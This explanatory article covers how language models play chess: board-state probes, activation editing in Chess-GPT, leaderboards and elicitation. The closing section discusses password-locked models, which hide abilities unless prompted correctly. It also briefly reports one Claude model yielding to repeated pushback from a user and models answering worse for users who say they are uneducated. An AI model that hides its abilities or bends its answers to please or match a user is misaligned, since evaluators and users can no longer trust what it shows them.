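Carlini expected tactical puzzles to be the hardest test for a model that only predicts the next move. The 3.5 million puzzles on Lichess come from real games, and each has a rating that depends on how often people solve it. He matched the puzzles against about 0.1% of Lichess games, which gave him several thousand puzzles with a full game record. The model passed a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

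The model solved one puzzle rated 2,600 by capturing on a defended square with its queen. The capture wins, though it looks like a blunder, because the pawn guarding the square has to stay where it is to prevent checkmate on the back row. The model also failed some trivial puzzles, including one where the answer was an obvious pawn push and it moved a different pawn.

Carlini then changed how the pieces had reached their squares, using proofgame, a program that finds a legal series of moves leading to a given position. The resulting games were absurd. In one, a player lets a pawn take the queen while promoting another pawn to a knight, and then gives away the knight too.

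With these histories, the model did only half as well on the same positions. A model that followed the position and always looked for the best move should have done equally well with either history. But a model that only continued familiar fragments should have solved almost nothing, because real games hardly ever look like these.

Carlini suggested two explanations. The model might have inferred from the absurd moves that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. Or the strange history might have caused errors in its internal representation of where the pieces were.

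If the model was imitating weak players, most of its wrong answers should be legal but poor moves, whereas confusion about the board should also lead to more illegal moves. Carlini counted both kinds of mistake as failures without separating them. Acher's games after random openings fit the weak-player explanation better, since the model almost always played legally, but ten random moves are much less disruptive than a whole game of nonsense.

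Part of the drop could also come from the model no longer recalling the original games, but this is unlikely to explain much of it. Those games were public, so OpenAI might have trained on some of them, and the model might have remembered how they continued. However, billions of chess games are available online, and even if OpenAI trained on 30 million, most of the puzzle games would probably not be among them.

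The model answered the Bongcloud with an equally bad king move, which also shows that earlier moves affect the quality of its play. Carlini's header named Magnus Carlsen as Black, and Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura had played this double Bongcloud in a well-known game. The model may have been continuing that game or, as Carlini guessed, treating the opening as a joke. White and Black had made only three moves between them, so confusion about the board can't have caused the bad move.

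### Asking a model where the pieces are

OpenAI has not released the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outsiders could study only its answers. Researchers can learn much more about small models they train themselves.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained language models on up to 200,000 chess games for *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), which first appeared as *Learning Chess Blindfolded*. They wrote each move in UCI notation, as a starting square and an ending square, which let them ask about the board with an ordinary prompt.

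Suppose a record reads "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6" and the tester adds "f1". The model has to complete a move from f1, but the record doesn't name the piece there. It is White's bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. To complete the move reliably, a model has to track which piece is on f1 and which squares are blocked.

The model chose a legal ending square 97.7% of the time when the prompt used the piece that the player really moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it used a different piece. The second case is a better test of whether a model follows the board, because the model can't answer by giving the most natural continuation.

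They also trained models on records that sometimes included the letter of the moving piece. A tester could then end the prompt with a piece's letter and see whether the model named a square where such a piece stood. It did so in 99.6% to 100% of tests.

Performance fell when the models could use only part of the game's history. A model that repeated fragments of familiar games should need mainly the last few moves, but tracking the board requires all of them, since a rook may stay in its corner for 30 moves.

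### How a linear probe works

Researchers can also look for the board inside a model. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from these numbers. To read what stands on c2, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on thousands of game records and save its activations after one chosen layer, at points where a player is about to move.
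2. Replay the same games with ordinary chess software and label each set of activations with what was really on c2. There are 13 options: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, or an empty square.
3. Train a table of weights that turns the activations into a score for each option, by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and take the most likely option as the answer.
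5. Test the finished probe on games that were not used to train it or the model.

For a model with 512 activations per token, the calculation is

P = softmax(A × W)

where A is the list of 512 activations, W is a table of 512 by 13 weights, and P holds the 13 probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there were just two options, with scores of 0 and 1.39, it would give them probabilities of about 20% and 80%.

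The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might learn to work out the position by itself. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so if it recovers the position accurately, the model must have already done most of the computation needed to work it out.

This kind of research first attracted wide attention with Othello. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves and recovered the board with nonlinear probes, and Nanda and colleagues later did so with linear probes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how 64 linear probes, one for each square, recovered the whole board almost perfectly.

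### The board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen did the same for chess. He trained two models, together known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million Lichess games in PGN. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both started with random weights and learned only to predict the next character. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which he rated at about 1,300.

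He trained 64 probes for positions with White to move and another 64 for Black, because the models seemed to represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black. He also trained probes to tell whether White was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050, and repeated everything on untrained models with random weights:

| Model | Squares identified correctly | Skill group identified correctly |
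|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The untrained models score surprisingly well because much of the board is easy to guess. At least half of the squares are always empty, and many pieces stay near where they started. An accuracy of 99.6% is much better, but it still means about one wrong square in every four positions.

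A good probe shows that the activations contain the board, but the model might not use that information to choose its moves. Karvonen tested this by editing the activations. He first found the piece that the model was most likely to move, such as a white pawn on c2. He then took the weights that the c2 probe used to detect a pawn and subtracted them from the model's activations, without changing the game record. In general, the edit was

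x′ = x + αp

where x is the list of activations, p is the direction taken from the probe, and α sets the size and sign of the change.

If the model used this information, it should now play as if the pawn were gone. Karvonen tested 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Most of the illegal moves were attempts to move that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal.

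After the edit, 92.0% of the model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, but only 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone. For example, a queen might move to c2 as if the square were empty. The edit appears to have done more than discourage the model from moving that piece, since that alone should have left nearly all its other moves legal on the original board.

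The crude edit also blurred the model's record of the other pawns, which probably explains some of the remaining illegal moves. When Karvonen tried different strengths of the edit for each position, he found one that produced legal moves about 98% of the time.

### Raising the model's estimate of the players

Karvonen's experiments with Chess-GPT also help answer Carlini's question about absurd game histories. When games started with 20 random moves, the larger model's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. This looks like strong evidence that the model had learned only superficial patterns.

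A blog post about the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, compares this to asking GPT-3 how to "sporgle a morgle". GPT-3 replied with more nonsense, but it was predicting how such a text would continue, so its reply did not prove that it was unable to identify the question as nonsense. Similarly, two people who open a game with 20 random moves are probably not good players, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves.

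Karvonen checked this with the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players.

He then raised the model's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, subtracted the weak average from the strong one, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. The table shows the models' scores against Stockfish level 0, with a draw counting as half a win:

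| Model and start | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The edit raised the larger model's score by 26.5 points in games with random openings but by less than three points in normal games, so it did not simply improve the model's chess in general. The model could already play much better after random openings but did not, apparently because it was predicting weak play.

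The edit restored about half of the lost points. Karvonen could not tell whether the model struggled with unfamiliar positions or whether a better edit would have recovered more. A target of 69.6% may also be too high. If the random openings often gave one side a winning position, as in Acher's games, even a strong player would lose some games.

This makes Carlini's weak-player explanation more convincing for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it does not rule out some confusion about the board, which could explain part of what the edit failed to restore.

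### A shortcut for check

The eight-layer Chess-GPT played many illegal moves when researchers removed the check sign ("+") from its game records. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf describes a student project that tested this more closely, using positions where the king was in check. In these positions, 99.3% of the model's moves were legal with the "+" and 57.6% without it.

A probe could identify 99.1% of the squares for this model, yet the model often missed that its king was under attack. It must have had most of the information it needed, but had learned to rely on the sign instead. A model can therefore represent where the pieces are and still use shortcuts instead of working out everything that follows from their positions.

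The team then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 games written without check signs. When the sign was missing, the share of its moves in check positions that were legal rose from 57.6% to 92.2%. The fine-tuning used less than a thousandth as many games as the original training, which suggests that the model could learn to detect checks from the board fairly easily once it could no longer rely on the sign.

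By contrast, removing the "x" that marks captures from the records lowered the share of legal moves from 99.1% to 89.6%. After fine-tuning without the "x", fewer than half of the model's moves were legal. The "x" may matter more to how the model processes a move, though the team also suspected that their training set-up was unsuitable.

Neither Carlini nor Acher tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without the usual signs, so its low rate of illegal moves might depend partly on shortcuts like this one.

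### What prediction can achieve from a known position

Models that receive the position directly show how well a network can play when it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people without searching through future moves. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

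It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it was not just looking up memorized positions. This makes it more plausible that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could reach a rating of about 1,750 by prediction alone.

However, the comparison is limited, because DeepMind's network was trained on a superhuman engine's evaluations of positions written in FEN, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct worked from game records and presumably learned mainly from human games. The program that earned the 2,895 rating also had a little outside help. If the network rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, played the one Stockfish rated highest. The program also adjusted the scores of moves that would repeat a position for the third time, because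 the network could not detect this from a FEN.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed about 2.5 million unusual positions, such as those with three white queens, from the training data of a similar network, then tested it on positions of this kind. When one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, 97.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 30.5% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

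Legal play carried over to strange positions much better than good judgement did, so a drop in strength after a strange opening is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the board. In unusual puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all of them attempts to move a pinned piece, and 342 of the positions contained a pinned piece. A player can make this mistake while knowing where every piece stands. Pinned pieces also accounted for three of the eight mistakes that Acher described for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

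More recent papers study how such networks choose moves. *Chessformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, one of the human-like Maia engines, and finds internal features that respond to forks and pins on particular squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero that won all five games without search against a human rated above 2,100. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier evidence that another Leela network had learned to look ahead internally.

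So a network that does not run a search program may still do some of the same calculations within its layers. But all of these networks receive the board square by square, and therefore cannot show whether a language model can reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Chess-GPT is much weaker at chess, but it provides better evidence on that question.

### From Chess-GPT to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

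Even Chess-GPT is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Chess-GPT has at most 50 million parameters, processes text one character at a time and was trained only on chess games. OpenAI's model was trained on general text, uses longer tokens and was instruction-tuned. Chess-GPT shows that training a model to predict game records can teach it to track the board, but another model might learn to play differently.

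The amount of chess data could matter a lot. Researchers found an editable board in an Othello model trained on millions of artificial games, but had poor results with one trained on about 130,000 human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small and trained Chess-GPT on about 120 times as many games. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from.

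Tests of later chat models do not settle the question either. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) found that the models made more illegal moves in less familiar positions, but the researchers gave them each position in FEN notation rather than a game record.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* proposes studying board tracking without access to a model's activations, by comparing the legal moves in the position the model predicts with those in the real position. This could in principle work for a closed model like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

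gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably followed the position, though imperfectly. Remembering fragments of games would not by itself explain why it kept to the rules after random openings, or why absurd game histories only halved the number of puzzles it solved. Its play also seems to have depended on what kind of game the record resembled. It is harder to say how often it lost track of a piece, because a wrong picture of the board can still lead to a legal move.

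## What do chess tests of later chat and reasoning models measure?

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have similar chess ratings on one leaderboard but are more than 1,600 points apart on another. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the leaderboard chessbench.ai, gave them ratings of 1,149 and 1,119 in July 2026. On chessbenchllm, which rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1,643, the table *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave Gemini up to 2,178 and GPT-5.5 no more than 523 in late 2026.

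A different rating scale could raise or lower both ratings, but it would be unlikely to create such a large gap between two nearly equal players. The two leaderboards must therefore measure partly different things.

### A conversation for every move

*LLM Chess* (December 2025) tested more than 50 models, including reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. For each move, the test starts a new conversation in which the model can ask for a drawing of the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. The model never sees the earlier moves. It loses the game if it makes three invalid attempts at one step of the conversation, or takes ten steps without moving. Games that reach 100 moves are draws.

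Each model played Black in 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random. The average results for 15 reasoning models and 29 others were:

| Result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

These averages leave out more than ten models that lost every game.

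The random program rarely beat a model at chess itself. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, lost 60% of its games, none by checkmate. For most models, a low score in this test mainly reflects difficulty with the conversation.

But some models followed the instructions perfectly and still could not win. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games, nearly all by reaching the move limit. It could request the board and the legal moves at any time, so this looks like weak play. GPT-4.1-mini also played poorly, lowering its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for the reasoning model o4-mini at its medium setting.

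The researchers then changed the format for two reasoning models at their low settings. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Format | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, moving as the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| FEN instead of a drawing | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, with no way to ask for legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard, plus the earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

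Each score comes from 30 games, so chance could produce gaps of 15 points or more. Even so, o4-mini's score rose from mediocre to nearly perfect when it received the same information without having to ask for it.

In *LLM Chess*, o4-mini's score fell by about 8 points, from 95.0% to 86.7%, when it lost access to the legal moves, and Grok 3 Mini's fell by about 27. The main text treats o4-mini's 86.7% as an improvement because it compares that score with the standard format. The appendix explains that the version without legal moves also switched to FEN, so the fair comparison is with the 95.0% o4-mini scored with both FEN and the legal moves.

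The researchers wanted to measure reasoning and instruction-following in a setting like the ones where AI agents work, not to find the prompt that produced the best chess. They left out the earlier moves partly because chess engines don't need them. That makes sense for their purpose, but it means the prompt lacks the kind of game record that language models learned from.

### Do models play down to a random opponent?

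In a LessWrong discussion of language models and chess, one serious player had expected models to do reasonably well against random moves if they could see the board and the legal moves. The player took the models' failure to do so as strong evidence against language models. The player could probably beat a random mover blindfolded, by their own estimate, so difficulty seeing the board could not fully explain the failure. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was doing better, but the player suspected it was only carrying out a search that used a great deal of computation. A simple program that looked three moves ahead would probably beat a random mover too.

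Another possible explanation is that a chat model plays weakly because its opponent moves at random. Chess-GPT seems to have behaved similarly, predicting weak moves after random openings.

If models play worse against opponents they recognize as weak, showing them the opponent's earlier moves should lower their scores, because those moves reveal the weakness. In *LLM Chess*, showing the moves instead raised Grok 3 Mini's score by 13 points and o4-mini's by 3, and the share of o4-mini's moves that were blunders fell by 9.6 percentage points. In Acher's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw all of its opponent's random moves in the game record and still won nearly every game it completed.

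One result does fit the idea. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting, drew three of its 30 games against the random mover. From o3's rating against an engine at that setting, the Elo formula predicts about one draw in 80 games. But a model could also draw such games by winning all the material and then failing to force checkmate before the move limit. At its medium setting, o3 won all 30 games.

Playing down is more plausible for a model that only continues a game record than for a reasoning model told to find a good move. The chat models could have missed some wins by playing down, but that doesn't explain why they lost most of their games by breaking the test's rules.

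### Engines, and other language models

Once the best models could beat an opponent that moved at random, the researchers tested them against Dragon, an engine whose 25 skill levels have estimated ratings on the Chess.com scale. The strongest model they tested this way, o3 at its low setting, earned a rating of 758, compared with about 611 for the average Chess.com user.

o3 scored 71.9% against level 5 of the engine, which is rated 750. That result alone implies a rating of about 910, so o3 must have done worse than expected against some of the other levels. One reason may be that the researchers counted technical failures, such as taking too long to answer, as losses in these games.

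Losses of this kind distort a rating most when the opponent is weak. Suppose a model forfeits 10% of its games whoever it plays. Against an otherwise equal opponent, it would score 45% instead of 50%, which lowers its estimated rating by about 35 points. But against the random mover, which *LLM Chess* rates at −122, it can't score more than 90%. Even if it otherwise played as well as Stockfish, its estimated rating from those games couldn't exceed about 260.

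The bottom of the scale is also partly a convention. On chessbenchllm, the player that makes random moves is rated 400 because Lichess ratings go no lower.

In *ChessArena*, which first appeared in September 2025, none of 13 language models could beat the amateur-level engine Maia-1100, and some lost to random moves. By late 2026, chessbenchllm had 20 entries for language models above Maia-1100, though several were the same model at different reasoning settings.

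Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, instead had the models play one another. It launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025 and held an exhibition tournament on 5–7 August. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists eight entrants, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that o3 won and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

Kaggle did not base its leaderboard on the three-day knockout, which is a poor way to rank players. Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches. The organisers, quoted by Chessdom, later put the number at 40 or more and said the models received only text, with no tools and no checking of their moves. In February 2026, Kelly reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had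 the highest ratings.

This design can show which model is better, but not how good any of them is, because they could all be weak. The Spectator's chess column *LLM Chess*, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, said the exhibition games began with sensible openings, nearly all Sicilian Defences, followed by serious errors. It still called the games a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier.

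### A list of legal moves for Claude

chessbench.ai, run by the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, is separate from the dataset called ChessBench on which Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks. Its most striking result concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the test supplied a list of the legal moves, the share of Opus's moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%.

The *ChessBench* summary presents this as proof that language models fail to keep track of the board. Another Claude model wrote the summary, and *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) describes how Claude first argued against jonathan's view of language models, then gave in after he pushed back repeatedly. The summary's figures are therefore more useful than its conclusion.

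Even with the list of legal moves, 27% of Opus's moves were illegal. Copying a move from the list doesn't require knowing where the pieces are, so part of the problem must have been something else, such as the answer format or the instructions.

The 8% is also very low for an Opus model. On chessbenchllm, the four versions from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, tested without reasoning, chose a legal move on the first attempt 90% to 95% of the time. Their prompt also lacked a list of legal moves, but it did describe the position. The summary does not identify the Opus version behind the 8% or describe the prompt it was given. Unless that version was a much weaker model, the low figure probably reflects the prompt more than the model's ability.

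chessbench.ai also gives each model a coherence score. This is the share of its moves that are legal, multiplied by the share of its games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.810 but had a higher rating, 1,149 against 1,029. Legal play helps a model's rating, then, but does not determine it.

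### Second attempts and single positions

Tests penalize illegal moves differently, and chessbenchllm allows a single retry, which makes a big difference. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning chose a legal move on its first attempt 97.2% of the time in that test. If every illegal move lost the game, it would get through 40 moves in only about a third of its games (0.972^40 ≈ 0.32). With one retry, it would do so in about 97% of them if its second attempts were as reliable as its first. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that chooses an illegal move in a position may well choose another on its retry.

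Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on single positions, so one mistake can't ruin a whole game. It generates games that start with six random moves by each side and continue with moves by a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish. It then picks positions with one best move that the weakened engine missed, and leaves out most of the obvious captures. The test doesn't show whether a model can avoid blundering for 40 moves in a row.

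Other testers give the models more help. The Lichess blog post *A Harness for LLM Chess* argues that language models are terrible at chess mostly because people prompt them badly. Its solution is a program that gives the models memory and structure and enforces legal moves. Better play with such a program would show that the prompt matters, but some of the improvement would come from the rules built into the program.

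### Time to reason

Most reasoning models let the tester choose how long they work on an answer. On chessbenchllm, this setting can change a rating by more than 1,000 points:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1,866 | 1,755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 623 | 1,963 |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | – | – | 1,430 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 |
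| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1,225 | 1,507 | 1,587 |

Many of these ratings come from only 20 to 60 games, so small differences mean little, though the large ones are far too big to be chance. A leaderboard that listed "Gemini 3 Pro" without its setting could misstate the model's rating by the difference between a beginner and a strong club player. The high setting cost about $2.19 per game and the medium one $0.26, which gives testers an obvious reason to use the weaker version.

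Extra reasoning helps models follow the rules as well as choose better moves. Gemini 3 Pro's share of legal first attempts rose from 95.2% at medium reasoning to 99.7% at high. *LLM Chess* also found gains of up to 20 percentage points when reasoning was raised from low to high. Running several copies of o4-mini and having another one combine their suggestions made little difference.

The exception is GPT-5.5, which improved with a little reasoning but not with more, and scored only 501 even at its highest setting. Chessbench.ai placed it almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so something in chessbenchllm's prompt or answer format may not suit it.

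### Whose skill does Queen's rating reflect?

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) presents Queen, a model that plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in words. Queen's rating on the Lichess scale was 2,697, compared with 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test.

In Queen, a 240-million-parameter network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes the position, and the language model SmolLM3-3B, which had little or no chess training, writes the answer. Extra layers between them let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes.

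The researchers trained Queen in three stages:

1. It learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square, from Leela's representation. Only the connecting layers and some new chess tokens changed during this stage.
2. It trained on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1,782.
3. Over seven rounds, it analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another language model combined the results into one explanation, and Queen trained on the explanations that survived a check by Stockfish. This raised its rating to 2,697.

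Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) argues that the skill comes from Leela. It reports that the Leela network alone is rated 2,987 and that removing it lowers Queen's rating from 2,697 to 514.

The second comparison is wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the version without Leela after the second stage, so it never had the seven rounds of further training, and its rating should be compared with 1,782. Its rating of 514 is the number their method gives a model that loses all 32 games, so the true rating could be much lower. A version that kept Leela but skipped the first stage also lost every game.

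Puzzles are more informative because they can distinguish between two models that both lose every game. After the second stage, the normal version avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of puzzles. The version without Leela did so in 9.7%, and the version that kept Leela but had not learned to read it did so in 1.3%. The language model therefore needed both Leela's knowledge of chess and training to use it.

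The researchers checked whether Queen was merely repeating Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. The choice hardly matters in such positions, so the rate of agreement in positions with only one good move would be better evidence of where Queen's strength comes from.

Queen's rating measures the whole system, so it is poor evidence of what a language model can do without such a network. With 32 games, chance could shift the rating by about 150 points either way, but that would not close the gap of nearly 500 points between Queen and Gemini.

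### Weak play or poor elicitation?

By late 2026, chessbenchllm had ratings for several of the newest models, but not for GPT-6.2:

| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 |
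| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | December 2025 | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

More than three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still led the non-reasoning models on the leaderboard by almost 1,000 points. Later models overtook it only when they reasoned before answering.

On chessbenchllm, GPT-4's rating of 6 is almost 400 points below the random mover's. Acher had measured it at about 1,300, on a different scale. Fewer than 1% of its outputs were illegal in his games, while 13% of its first attempts were illegal on chessbenchllm. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4, and their prompts differed. Acher sent one move per message, while chessbenchllm describes the whole position each time. GPT-4 was never a strong player in public tests, but its rating below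 random play mostly reflects how poorly the test drew out its ability.

Newer models' ratings also depend on the test. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, scored 1,822 in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues and 735 on chessbenchllm, though both ratings are meant to be on a Lichess scale. A general difference between the tests can't explain this gap of nearly 1,100 points, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's two ratings, 2,201 and 2,178, are almost the same. Some models seem to play well in almost any reasonable format, and others in only a few.

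The strongest models are now limited mostly by how well they play. GPT-6 Astra chose a legal move at the first attempt 99.5% of the time, or about one illegal attempt in every five games of 40 moves, and it got a second try after an illegal attempt. It lost 28 of its 61 games, and most of those losses probably came from being outplayed rather than from illegal moves.

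## What does failure in a chat window say about a model's abilities?

When his first chess bot failed, Slatton wrote that GPT-4 could not play chess. His tests supported only the narrower claim that GPT-4 played badly with the prompts he had tried. His conclusion also assumed that a model able to play chess would have done so with those prompts.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it exhibits it with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. In chess,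 an unfinished PGN record is clearly reasonable, and a prompt containing Stockfish's choice of move clearly isn't. A list of the legal moves is somewhere in between, because it supplies some of the rules but no judgement about which move is best.

By these definitions, a model has the ability if it plays well with at least one reasonable prompt. Even many failures can't prove that a model lacks the ability, because a better prompt might exist. Failures are still evidence against the ability, but their strength depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test.

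### What one failure is worth

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to play a full game of legal chess. An unable model always fails the test. An able one fails nine times in ten, because the chat format gets in its way. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

P(able | fails) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

The tester started at 0.50 and has learned almost nothing. With a better test, which an able model fails only one time in ten, the same result means much more:

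P(able | fails) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Both failure rates are realistic. Chapman's figures imply roughly these rates for gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct over 40 moves.

Each failure in the weak test multiplies the odds that the model is able by 0.9, so it takes 28 failures to bring the probability from 0.5 to below 0.05. In the better test, two failures bring it to about 0.01. But these calculations assume the failures are independent. If the format is the cause, the model will mostly fail for the same reason in all 28 games, and the later games will add little evidence about how it would play in another format. Kuo and colleagues' first 1,000 games measured gpt-3.5-turbo's play in one chat format very precisely, but were much weaker evidence about its play from a game record.

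Passing a weak test can be much stronger evidence about a model's ability than failing it. If a model with the ability would pass 10% of the time, and a model without it would pass by luck 1% of the time, a single pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to about 0.91.

The starting probability matters too. A person who had read about GPT-2's chess might have started at 0.1, and one failure in the weak test would have lowered that only to 0.09. They may have been right to doubt the model, but the failed game would have given them little additional reason to.

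### The case against quick dismissals

Slatton worked hard on his prompts to get chat models to play chess, as did Kuo and colleagues, but the explanations they added led them away from the format that worked. The models' failures were therefore weaker evidence of inability than the amount of work suggested.

Chapman and Dynomight improved the models' play by changing the layout, and the improvement was larger than we would expect if the models had simply been unable to follow a game. This counts against a plausible explanation from one LessWrong commenter, who was 85% confident that changing the prompt would not prevent ChatGPT's illegal moves, because the model could not keep track of the board. The commenter was right, though, that forbidding illegal moves wouldn't help.

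Outsiders also did not know that OpenAI had selected good PGN games for GPT-4's training. A tester who knew this would have thought it more likely that GPT-4 could play, and would probably have tried a PGN record first.

### Is chess a fair example?

Many of the models that looked bad at chess in 2023 and 2024, such as text-davinci-003 and the open models Dynomight tested, never turned out to be good at it. Anyone who concluded that a model was bad at chess after one bad game may have usually been right.

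A model that fails a weak test may well be unable to play chess, but the failure is little evidence of that. Suppose 20 out of 100 models can play, and a tester gives all 100 the weak test. All 80 models that cannot play fail, and so do 18 of the 20 that can. Of the 98 that fail, 80 cannot play, or about 82%. But the tester could have said "cannot" about every model without testing any of them and been right 80% of the time.

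The success of one model also did not show that the others were equally good. Slatton later believed that GPT-4 played at 1,800, based on games by a different model. Acher's tests of GPT-4 suggest that both this conclusion and Slatton's earlier one about GPT-4 were too extreme.

A more serious objection is that chess may be a special case. It has an exact text format, PGN, that people have used for decades, and OpenAI selected good games for training. Few other tasks have an equivalent format that could bring out a strong performance. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that only a few natural elicitation failures were known, which made the problem hard to study systematically.

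Some evidence comes from other tasks, however. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which is a little like Chess-GPT predicting weak moves after a weak opening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the amount of text a model may process while it works can greatly affect its performance. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models tested could complete it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

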